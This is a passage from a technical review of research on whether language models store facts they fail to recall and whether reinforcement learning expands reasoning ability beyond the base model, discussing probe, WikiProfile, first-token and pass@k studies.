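In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. When trained only on statements about husbands, it gives every candidate wife the same score. Their remedy is to add statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These contain no information about who married whom, but in the simplified model they lead training to a different solution that includes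 the reverse link. In a real model with a billion parameters, adding them raised reversal accuracy from near zero to as much as 50%. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it doesn't explain how a model would learn that.

The training objective also affects whether a model can answer reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on a reversal task for GLM, a model with a different pretraining objective, and 0% for Llama. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry trained models to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence, and these models could answer many reversed questions. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never blanked out the first-named item. Even in the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart,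 as if the model had stored two separate entries, though the researchers' tests would miss a complicated link between the two.

On this evidence, a model that fails a reversed question probably has no entry for the fact in that direction. Whether it "has the fact" then depends on whether "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" count as one fact or two. Anya's employer is a clearer example, because the model does write the answer, but in a different setting.

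### How much of this happens with real text

Popular facts mostly avoid this problem because the web states them in many different ways. It describes Abraham Lincoln in thousands of wordings and orders, and the successful biography models were trained on similarly varied text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) links a model's accuracy on a question to the number of pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer. This finding fits the biography experiments, but it can't distinguish facts the model never stored from facts it stored badly. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that the reversal problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because even a very large collection of text mentions most things rarely.

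The synthetic results probably overstate the risk that rare facts are stored in a form questions cannot reach. A minor chemist with one web page is like Anya with one biography, but the model has also read varied descriptions of millions of other people. The celebrity experiment suggests that reading these teaches the model to tie facts to names in general, at least for pages written in a familiar style.

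Measured effects of rewording are much smaller in large models. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a test on an early version of that trillion-parameter model. The model scored 23.76% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, after training on Wikipedia-style text repeated ten times, and 28.94% after seeing ten different rewordings once each. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained Llama on facts about companies and found that the benefit levelled off at around three paraphrases.

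*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the pretraining of OLMo models. The models gained more from exact repeats than from paraphrases at first, but they forgot the repeated facts faster, and the two ended up about level.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, suggest how to reconcile these results. They trained models on 36 recent scientific papers, legal opinions and medical cases. Paraphrases helped when each update to the weights used a small batch of text, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The benefit mostly disappeared with the large batches typical of real pretraining, perhaps because the unrelated text in each batch already prevents the model from memorising sentences too rigidly.

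Retelling a document as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers still helped. When the researchers resumed a 7-billion-parameter model's own pretraining for 100 steps, its score on multiple-choice questions about the documents rose from 34.3% to 37.2% with exact repeats, 37.5% with paraphrases and 42.3% with retellings alone. The retellings contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did. So variety seems to matter in realistic training too, but swapping in synonyms is not enough, and the gains in these studies were all much smaller than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6%.

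### What follows for the behavioural claim

If Anya is in the second half of the people, the fine-tuned biography model meets the conditions of the behavioural claim. It stored her employer during pretraining, since it could complete her biography. Fine-tuning then taught it to answer questions, which it does almost perfectly for the people in its fine-tuning data. But it still gets the answer wrong when asked where Anya worked, because it has no way to get from her name to her employer.

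For this fact, the storage premise is true but the elicitation premise is false, as in the imagined case where no prompt could bring out the chemist's birthday.

This result doesn't refute the behavioural claim, which concerns questions that the assistant gets right, because here the assistant fails too. It even partly supports the claim. If practice at answering questions can't make a badly stored fact retrievable, then the facts that a lightly fine-tuned assistant states were probably retrievable by questions before fine-tuning. This inference is weaker for heavy post-training, which may restate a fact in enough new ways to make it retrievable.

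A researcher can look for such cases by testing a base model twice on each fact, once with the opening of a training passage that states it and once with a well-made few-shot question. If the model completes the passage but keeps giving wrong answers in the right format, a better few-shot prompt is unlikely to help. The researcher can then check how many ways the training data words the fact and in what order it presents the fact's parts.

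## Facts that finished assistants hold but fail to state

The biography models were small, and Allen-Zhu and Li designed their training text to expose the problem. Finished assistants are a more realistic test. They try to answer almost every factual question, so their factual errors rarely come from lacking the habit of answering. Yet three studies have found that assistants fail to state many facts they hold. All three tested post-trained models, so they bear on base models only indirectly. But they do test an assumption behind the behavioural claim, that a model will state a fact if it holds the fact and is disposed to answer.

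### Ranking answers instead of writing them

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked at how a model ranks possible answers, as well as at which answer it writes. Their measure, K, depends on a method for scoring answers:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}.$$

Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*. "Mary Shelley" and "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" are correct, while "Percy Shelley", "Bram Stoker" and "Lord Byron" are wrong, so there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If the method ranks "Percy Shelley" above one of the correct answers but orders the other five pairs correctly, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

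The researchers compared external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, with an internal score. The external scores included the probability of writing the answer and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

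The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The answers to these questions are hard to guess. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model graded them. If the reference answer was not among them, the researchers added it.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The table shows how the candidate answers ranked by Gemma's scores.

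| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranked the two correct answers highest. However, K depends only on this ranking, and the probe gave even its top answer less than a 50% chance of being right.

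In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher average K than any external score. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was good at judging proposed answers. Much of what the probe found in Llama could therefore be learned from the model's own output by proposing the right answer and having Llama judge it.

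For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model never wrote it, and sampling more answers would help little in these cases. The share is still 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers' counts for the questions about spouses give an average of more than 200 candidates per question, and a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

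When the list of candidate answers always included the reference answer, the probe ranked a correct answer first for 32.0% of questions, while the model's ordinary answer was correct for 21.2%. Because the probe ranked a wrong answer first for about two thirds of the questions, hidden knowledge of this kind does not explain most of the model's errors.

### How much the probe might add

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on different questions from the ones they tested and removed overlaps, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. But it may have learned partly to spot well-formed answers. The correct answers in its training data were the model's own top choices and matched the reference exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces odder text. The reference answers that the researchers added to the test lists were presumably well formed, so the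 probe could have scored them highly partly for that reason.

Probes of a model's activations may be picking up features of the visible text rather than knowledge the model fails to state. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a classifier using ten such features matched or beat the probes on answers that models generated themselves. The external scores in *Inside-Out* all came from the model's probabilities, so they don't rule out this explanation for its results.

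The same paper also tested a task in which the wording gives no clue to the answer. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, compared with 0.50 for guessing from the text. On paths too long for the model to track, the probe found almost nothing. The short-path result shows that models can have information that their output doesn't show, although here the information is about a puzzle in the prompt, not a stored fact.

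Other work finds that activations often add little information beyond the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed about 60% of the probe signal, averaged over 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how well a detector separates right from wrong responses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding activations to a detector that used only the output improved its score by 0.002 to 0.06.

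A probe can also pick up something other than truth. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge. When a strong association leads a model to a wrong answer, such as the one between B58 and BMW, the model goes through nearly the same internal steps as in correct recall. The probe did rank "BMW" near the bottom in that case, but one example can't establish whether it detects truth.

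In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes of the model's own activations did no better than probes of other models' activations. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. K avoids this particular problem because it compares candidate answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for all of them.

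The 40% gap probably overstates how much knowledge these models contain but don't express, since some of the gap may come from the wording of the answers. Getting the model to write the missing facts would be more convincing, and it requires no probe.

### Encoded facts that models don't recall

Calderon and colleagues took this approach with WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model had encoded it, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the word "bassist" and asked for the rest, or replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. To test whether the model knew it, they removed the passage and asked who the bassist was. They also asked the reverse question, which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. They worded both questions in two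 ways.

The model answers each question eight times and passes it if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either test that includes the passage, and as known only if it passes all four questions without the passage.

Across 13 models, this produced more than four million responses. The best models tested, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they wrote out intermediate text first, which is called thinking.

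Size helped much more with storage than with recall. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts the model failed to encode from 85% to 23%, but the share it had encoded and couldn't recall grew to as much as 40% when the model answered without thinking first.

Some of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes every one of four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would then encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts but know only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$, which is close to the reported gap even though no test is harder than another. Results for the same fact are far from independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. Still, the gap is smaller when only the direct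 questions are counted, with GPT-5 recalling 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

The comparison between popular and rare facts is better evidence of a recall problem, because the definitions are the same for both. The table gives percentages for Gemini-3-Pro. Popular facts come from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and rare facts from the least viewed fifth.

| Measure | Popular | Rare |
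|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Recalled without thinking, of those encoded | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Recalled with thinking allowed, of those encoded | 95.9 | 83.4 |

The model had encoded nearly all the rare facts but had much more trouble recalling them. Wording doesn't seem to be the cause, since the researchers found no significant difference in 104 comparisons between questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia text and more natural ones.

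GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts when asked in reverse, about nine percentage points fewer than when asked directly. But when the models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure to recall links that models have encoded in both directions.

The multiple-choice results have a simpler explanation. Once "Love and Money" appears as an option, the model can go from the band to its bassist, which is the direction it learned, and check whether he was Bobby Paterson. It doesn't need a separate link from Paterson to the band. The results are therefore compatible with the view that models often store a fact in only one direction.

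### What the Wikipedia passage supplies

The encoding test also has a weakness because a passage can help a model infer an answer it never stored. If a passage describes a musician's childhood and early concerts in Glasgow, a model might guess that the musician's first band formed there. The researchers tried to exclude facts that are easy to guess, and they turned thinking off during the encoding tests to discourage inference. The smallest Gemma model failed on most of the passages, which suggests that the passages don't make the answers obvious. But stronger models can guess better, which may explain some of the improvement with size. A good check would be to count how many passages a model completes correctly when they describe events after its pretraining.

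Results from models trained to think provide some evidence that the encoding test measures whether a model has stored a fact. Thinking helped these models recover 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that had failed the test. If passing the test only showed that a fact was easy to guess from its passage, it would be less clear why passing predicts recall without the passage. But some facts may just be easier than others in any setting.

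The figure of 95% to 98% doesn't extend to facts in general, because pretraining data covers Wikipedia unusually well. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because they wanted facts that models were likely to have encoded, and they warn that the results may not apply to other text. Pretraining data may cover the subjects of even the least viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages much better than a minor chemist who appears on one university web page.

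### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps models answer even one-step factual questions, such as naming a band's bassist. They used models whose thinking can be switched on or off, so both conditions shared the same weights. On factual questions, thinking raised the chance of getting at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts, and in one case nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as complex did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

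Part of the benefit of thinking came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler contains no information, but it raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and no amount of it matched real thinking.

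Most of the benefit came from what the model wrote. The researchers collected the facts it had mentioned while thinking and removed statements that gave away the answer. Putting the remaining facts in the prompt, with thinking turned off, recovered most of the gain. These facts seem to work much like the Wikipedia passage in the encoding test, except that the model writes them itself. But the model can also make up facts, and when it did so while thinking, its final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong.

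*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models produce their best reasoning by default for maths and code, but not for factual questions. Reinforcement learning can teach them to recall facts better. This training could make a model more accurate without teaching it any of the tested facts.

Asking a model to reason step by step may not be enough to make it state the facts it holds. When Calderon and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 models, which they classed as not optimised for thinking, the models were more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right consistently. Models trained to think improved on both measures. Their training may have taught them to retrieve facts, but they also differed from Gemma in size, data and other post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training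 them to think.

### Giving the model the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) put the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. This is a much smaller aid than a passage or a page of thinking. They tested 16 assistants from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions in English.

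This method reveals the whole answer when it is a single token, so the main results cover only longer answers. Giving a model the correct first token fixed between 22% and 49% of its errors, depending on the model. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share fixed was between 40% and 50% for all but the three weakest models, regardless of size.

The first token had to be correct for accuracy to improve. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by an average of 23 points. In tests on Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and starting the reply with a general phrase such as "my answer is" made almost no difference.

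The right first token might help only because it is a clue. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris after hearing that it starts with P. The token is less of a clue if the model had already given it a high probability. The table groups errors by where the correct first token ranked among the model's choices, averaged over the 16 models. In the other 7% of errors, the model's first token was already correct.

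| Rank of the correct first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

The top row is the strongest evidence of failed recall, because the model had nearly chosen the right start itself. In the bottom row, the model gave the token a probability below 1 in 1,000, so supplying it added about 10 bits of information or more, and many of those corrections could be educated guesses.

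To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues ran a control on four of the models, using questions for which the correct start was not among the model's likely choices:

1. They paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as two questions about places.
2. They asked each question once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's, which was wrong for that question.
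3. They compared how confidently the model continued from each token, counting only cases where it had given the two tokens similar probabilities beforehand.

Each token was correct for one question and wrong for the other, so a token that is easy to continue in any context couldn't bias the comparison. Both tokens usually made the model change its answer. The model continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases. If the correct token were only a clue, the model should have continued both with equal confidence on average.

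This is good evidence that the models recognised some of the correct starts, but the effect is modest. If a model always recognised the right start for a share $f$ of the questions and was equally likely to favour either token for the rest, it would favour the correct one in

$$f + \frac{1-f}{2}$$

of cases. Results of 60% and 67% correspond to values of $f$ of about 20% and 33%. On this simple reading, the models recognised the correct start in a minority of these harder cases.

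Sampled reasoning without a hint provides further evidence. Llama-3.1 8B reached the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 77% of the errors that the first-token hint corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Some of those right answers could be lucky guesses, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone.

The models could rarely use this recognition without help. In one test, Llama-3.1 8B tried a start for each of the 36 letters and digits, then chose among the resulting answers by its own probabilities. Accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%, although at least one of the 36 answers was right for 64.2% of the questions. The model often gave a correct start a higher probability than an arbitrary wrong one, but it usually gave a still higher probability to the wrong start it had originally chosen.

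### From assistants back to base models

Ordinary post-training adds few facts, so a fact encoded in an assistant was probably already encoded in its base model. These studies therefore lend some support to the storage premise, at least for well-covered facts. The support is weaker when developers haven't disclosed what they trained the assistant on after pretraining.

It is harder to infer how well a base model recalls facts. It might have the same difficulty as its assistant, in which case a few-shot prompt that only shows it how to answer wouldn't bring out these facts. But post-training might also have caused some of the difficulty, as Calderon and colleagues mention. Kaplan and colleagues showed experimentally that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model worse at recalling old ones, so some facts that an assistant fails to state may have been easier to get from its base model.

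Calderon and colleagues estimate that the best models state 10% to 20% of the facts in WikiProfile only after thinking. These facts matter most for the behavioural claim, because a disposition to answer isn't enough to recall them. If a base model could also recall them when prompted with examples of someone listing related facts before answering, thinking would be one more behaviour that post-training makes routine. If it couldn't, post-training would have improved the model's recall itself, and the elicitation premise would be false for those facts.

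Running WikiProfile on a base model and on the assistant trained from it, with few-shot prompts for the questions, would help decide between these possibilities.

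## Whether reasoning skill is also already in the base model

Thinking before answering helps assistants recall facts, and developers largely use reinforcement learning to train models to do it. The extended version of the behavioural claim holds that the base model already has the skills its assistant shows, including reasoning skills such as solving a maths problem in many steps, and that post-training only makes the model use them. Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a rule checks the model's own answers and the model usually sees no worked solutions.

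### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

Researchers test the claim with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. As with the guessed birthdays, this is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that each independent attempt succeeds. With a success rate of 1% per attempt, pass@k is 63% at $k = 100$. Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large $k$ estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

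Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 30%. The trained model is far more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the base model still has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 500 attempts. If only the trained model could solve the problem, the base model would fail no matter how many attempts it made. So when a base model catches up given many attempts, training has probably made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already write.

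Lucky answers weaken this inference. In AIME, an American competition for strong school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 23% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 256 attempts.

Given unlimited attempts, even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof of any theorem, so "can solve" has to mean "can solve within a stated number of attempts". Chance still affects the count of solved problems, since a model with a 1% success rate on a problem will fail 64 attempts in a row more than half the time.

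### Base models that catch up

The best-known comparison comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For maths, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. Both received the same prompt, with no solved examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

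The trained versions were more accurate on one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all six sets of maths problems once the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. The 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at $k = 128$ on a set called Minerva. One trained version led by nearly 30 points on a single attempt, and that lead also disappeared as $k$ increased.

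To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind those given to the hardest questions, which a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained version for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain many of the correct answers on GSM8K, but the AIME sample is too small to show whether the same is true for hard problems.

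They conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities are "bounded by the base model". Their results support a weaker claim, that this training mostly made solutions the base model already produced more likely, and sometimes lost others by concentrating on fewer approaches. The results don't show whether the base model limits all such training. Liu, Diao and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. If so, the models in the original comparison may not have been trained for long enough.

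### Twenty-nine problems, and a lot of formatting

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose its most probable token but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
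|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved by the base model (%) | 23.5 | 60 | 78 | 91 | 97 | 100 |

The base model could solve every problem that training had appeared to make solvable. But a single attempt at these problems already succeeded nearly a quarter of the time, so they were far from the limit of the model's ability. The result is strong for easy problems but provides little evidence about hard ones.

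In their main experiment, Du and colleagues trained a small assistant model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward that required the right answer to appear inside a particular marker. Accuracy under this requirement rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When they ignored formatting and checked only the answer, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from better formatting of answers the model could already work out.

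Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when counting correct answers in any format, so better formatting can't explain the gain. This fits the argument in *ProRL* that the length of training matters, though the earlier model might also have solved the extra problems given enough attempts.

They also compared reinforcement learning with few-shot prompting. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, harder than GSM8K. The table gives percentages.

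| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, no examples | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| Before reinforcement learning, with examples | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| After reinforcement learning, no examples | 76.0 | 61.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, with examples | 73.2 | 45.0 |

On GSM8K, a few solved examples helped almost as much as training. On MATH-500 they closed only about a third of the gap, but they may have been bad examples for this test, because they also lowered the trained model's score to 45.0% (last row). The remaining gap is therefore doubtful evidence of a skill that prompting can't bring out.

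### A few decisions the base model would not make

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied where in an answer the improvement from reinforcement learning arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, tested it on 120 AIME problems, and then had the base model write answers with various kinds of help. In the most successful version, they ran both models side by side and let the base model write the answer, substituting the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed.

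| How the answer is written | Correct on one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7 |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the base model recovered 90.5% of the gain. The single word "Alright" recovered 35% of it. The trained model begins its answers with this word, which probably signals that careful reasoning follows, as "Okay" does in Olmo 3.

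Borrowing 4% of the tokens is a lot of help, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds very little. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per answer, each chosen by a model that could see the problem. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, but some changed a number or began a check.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to replace the trained model with simple rules. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, so one rule forced the base model to write "Wait" in places similar to those where the trained model did. Accuracy fell to 4.5%, so the habit of pausing to check does harm when applied without regard to the problem. These results count against the idea that the gain consists of a few general writing habits.

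Giving both models more attempts shows the pattern that Yue and colleagues had reported. The table gives pass@k as a percentage.

| Model | $k = 1$ | $k = 16$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ | $k = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| The two combined | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The base model matched the trained model at 256 attempts, but only final answers were graded, and AIME answers are whole numbers, so with that many attempts some could be right by luck. The combination solved more problems than the trained model, apparently because it kept more of the base model's variety, but its lead over the base model could be chance. Zhang and colleagues say these results do not establish that training created reasoning the base model could not have produced.

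### Agents that search

Most arguments for expansion are about agents, which are models that use tools over several rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the director's name and then use it in another search.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions of this kind, with up to five rounds of searching. It solved 77 before reinforcement learning and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. On a single attempt the trained model did slightly worse (33.5% against 36.3%), but it moved ahead as the number of attempts grew, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in maths.

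However, six questions are weak evidence for this conclusion. If each question had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The starting model was also an assistant, so its results aren't direct evidence about base models.

A comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. A copy fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems solved only 73 of the questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy did not, while the copy solved only one that the other model missed. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to shifting probability among search strategies the model already had. On their account, this shift alone can let a model solve new questions within a fixed number of attempts.

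*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) reports larger gains for an agent that searches big document collections. After three rounds of training on biomedical questions, the agent's best answer in two attempts scored higher on average than the starting model's best in 16. In another run, the developers left out of training the prompts that the starting model had failed 16 times, but the trained agent could solve 37.2% of them at least sometimes.

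The 37.2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because some prompts would move from unsolved to solved without further training. If the starting model has a 5% chance of solving a prompt on each attempt, it fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, and another 16 attempts would then succeed at least once 56% of the time. Sampling the starting model again would show how many prompts change this way.

*KARL* identifies one ability that improved. When the record of its searches grows too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. The starting model scored 0.44 on a set of hard search questions when it did both the searching and the summarising. The score rose to 0.54 when the trained model took over only the summarising, to 0.46 when it took over only the searching, and to 0.57 when it did both. Most of the gain came from better choices about what to keep in the summaries. Better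 instructions for summarising might have brought out the same ability in the starting model, which was already an assistant rather than a base model.

### Training that begins early in pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. At 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

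They suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes the narrowing that others have blamed on reinforcement learning, because it trains the model on solutions to the same questions and leaves less to discover. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both studied maths models trained without supervised fine-tuning, and the base models still caught up. Assistant-style text in those models' pretraining data might have had a similar effect, but Bansal and colleagues' data also included instruction examples.

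Some training runs that started from the earliest copies failed, and the reported scores exclude them. Reinforcement learning also helped less on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining increased the benefit of reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did. Even if reinforcement learning builds skill here, the amount it can build depends heavily on what the model got from pretraining.

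### Changing what the training rewards

Some of the narrowing may come from the objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate $p$, which is pass@1. It therefore gains as much from raising a problem's success rate from 50% to 60% as from 1% to 11%, although only the latter brings a nearly unsolvable problem within reach. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising $\log p$ instead, which one can write as

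$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Maximising $\log p$ therefore rewards the model for improving pass@k at every $k$, with less weight on larger $k$. The ordinary objective includes only the $k = 1$ term. With $\log p$, a problem with a 1% success rate gets 50 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. Under GRPO, a common method that compares attempts within a group, it gets about five times the weight.

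The change takes one line of code, though with a limited number of attempts it can include only the first terms of the sum, which makes it an approximation. The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on four sets of maths problems. With this change, pass@k rose above the base model's in seven of the eight cases, while training with GRPO lowered it at large $k$. Learning from rewards therefore does not inevitably cause the narrowing.

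This method still gets no signal from a problem if every attempt fails. To get past that limit, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, searched for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. Across five starting models, several of them assistants, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

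The teacher's solutions came from outside the starting models, so this improvement can't show what those models already contained. Sixty worked solutions could supply few facts about the world, but they could demonstrate a method that applies to thousands of problems, as long division does.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how many attempts the researchers allowed. The table covers the studies that compared pass@k (the best score in $k$ attempts) without changing the objective or adding a teacher.

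| Study | Starting model | Most attempts | Ahead at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, maths | Base | 128 to 1,024 | Starting model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Base | 256 | Neither |
| Zhai and colleagues, two-step searches | Assistant | 64 | Trained model |
| Bansal and colleagues, GSM8K | Base, partly pretrained | 32 | Trained model |
| *KARL* | Assistant | 16 | Trained model |

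All the studies in which the trained model stayed ahead stopped at 64 attempts or fewer. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained was also ahead of its base model at 64 attempts, by more than eight points, but the lead was gone by 256. If they had stopped at 64, their result would have looked like an expansion of ability. The starting models in the studies that reported expansion might therefore also have caught up with more attempts.

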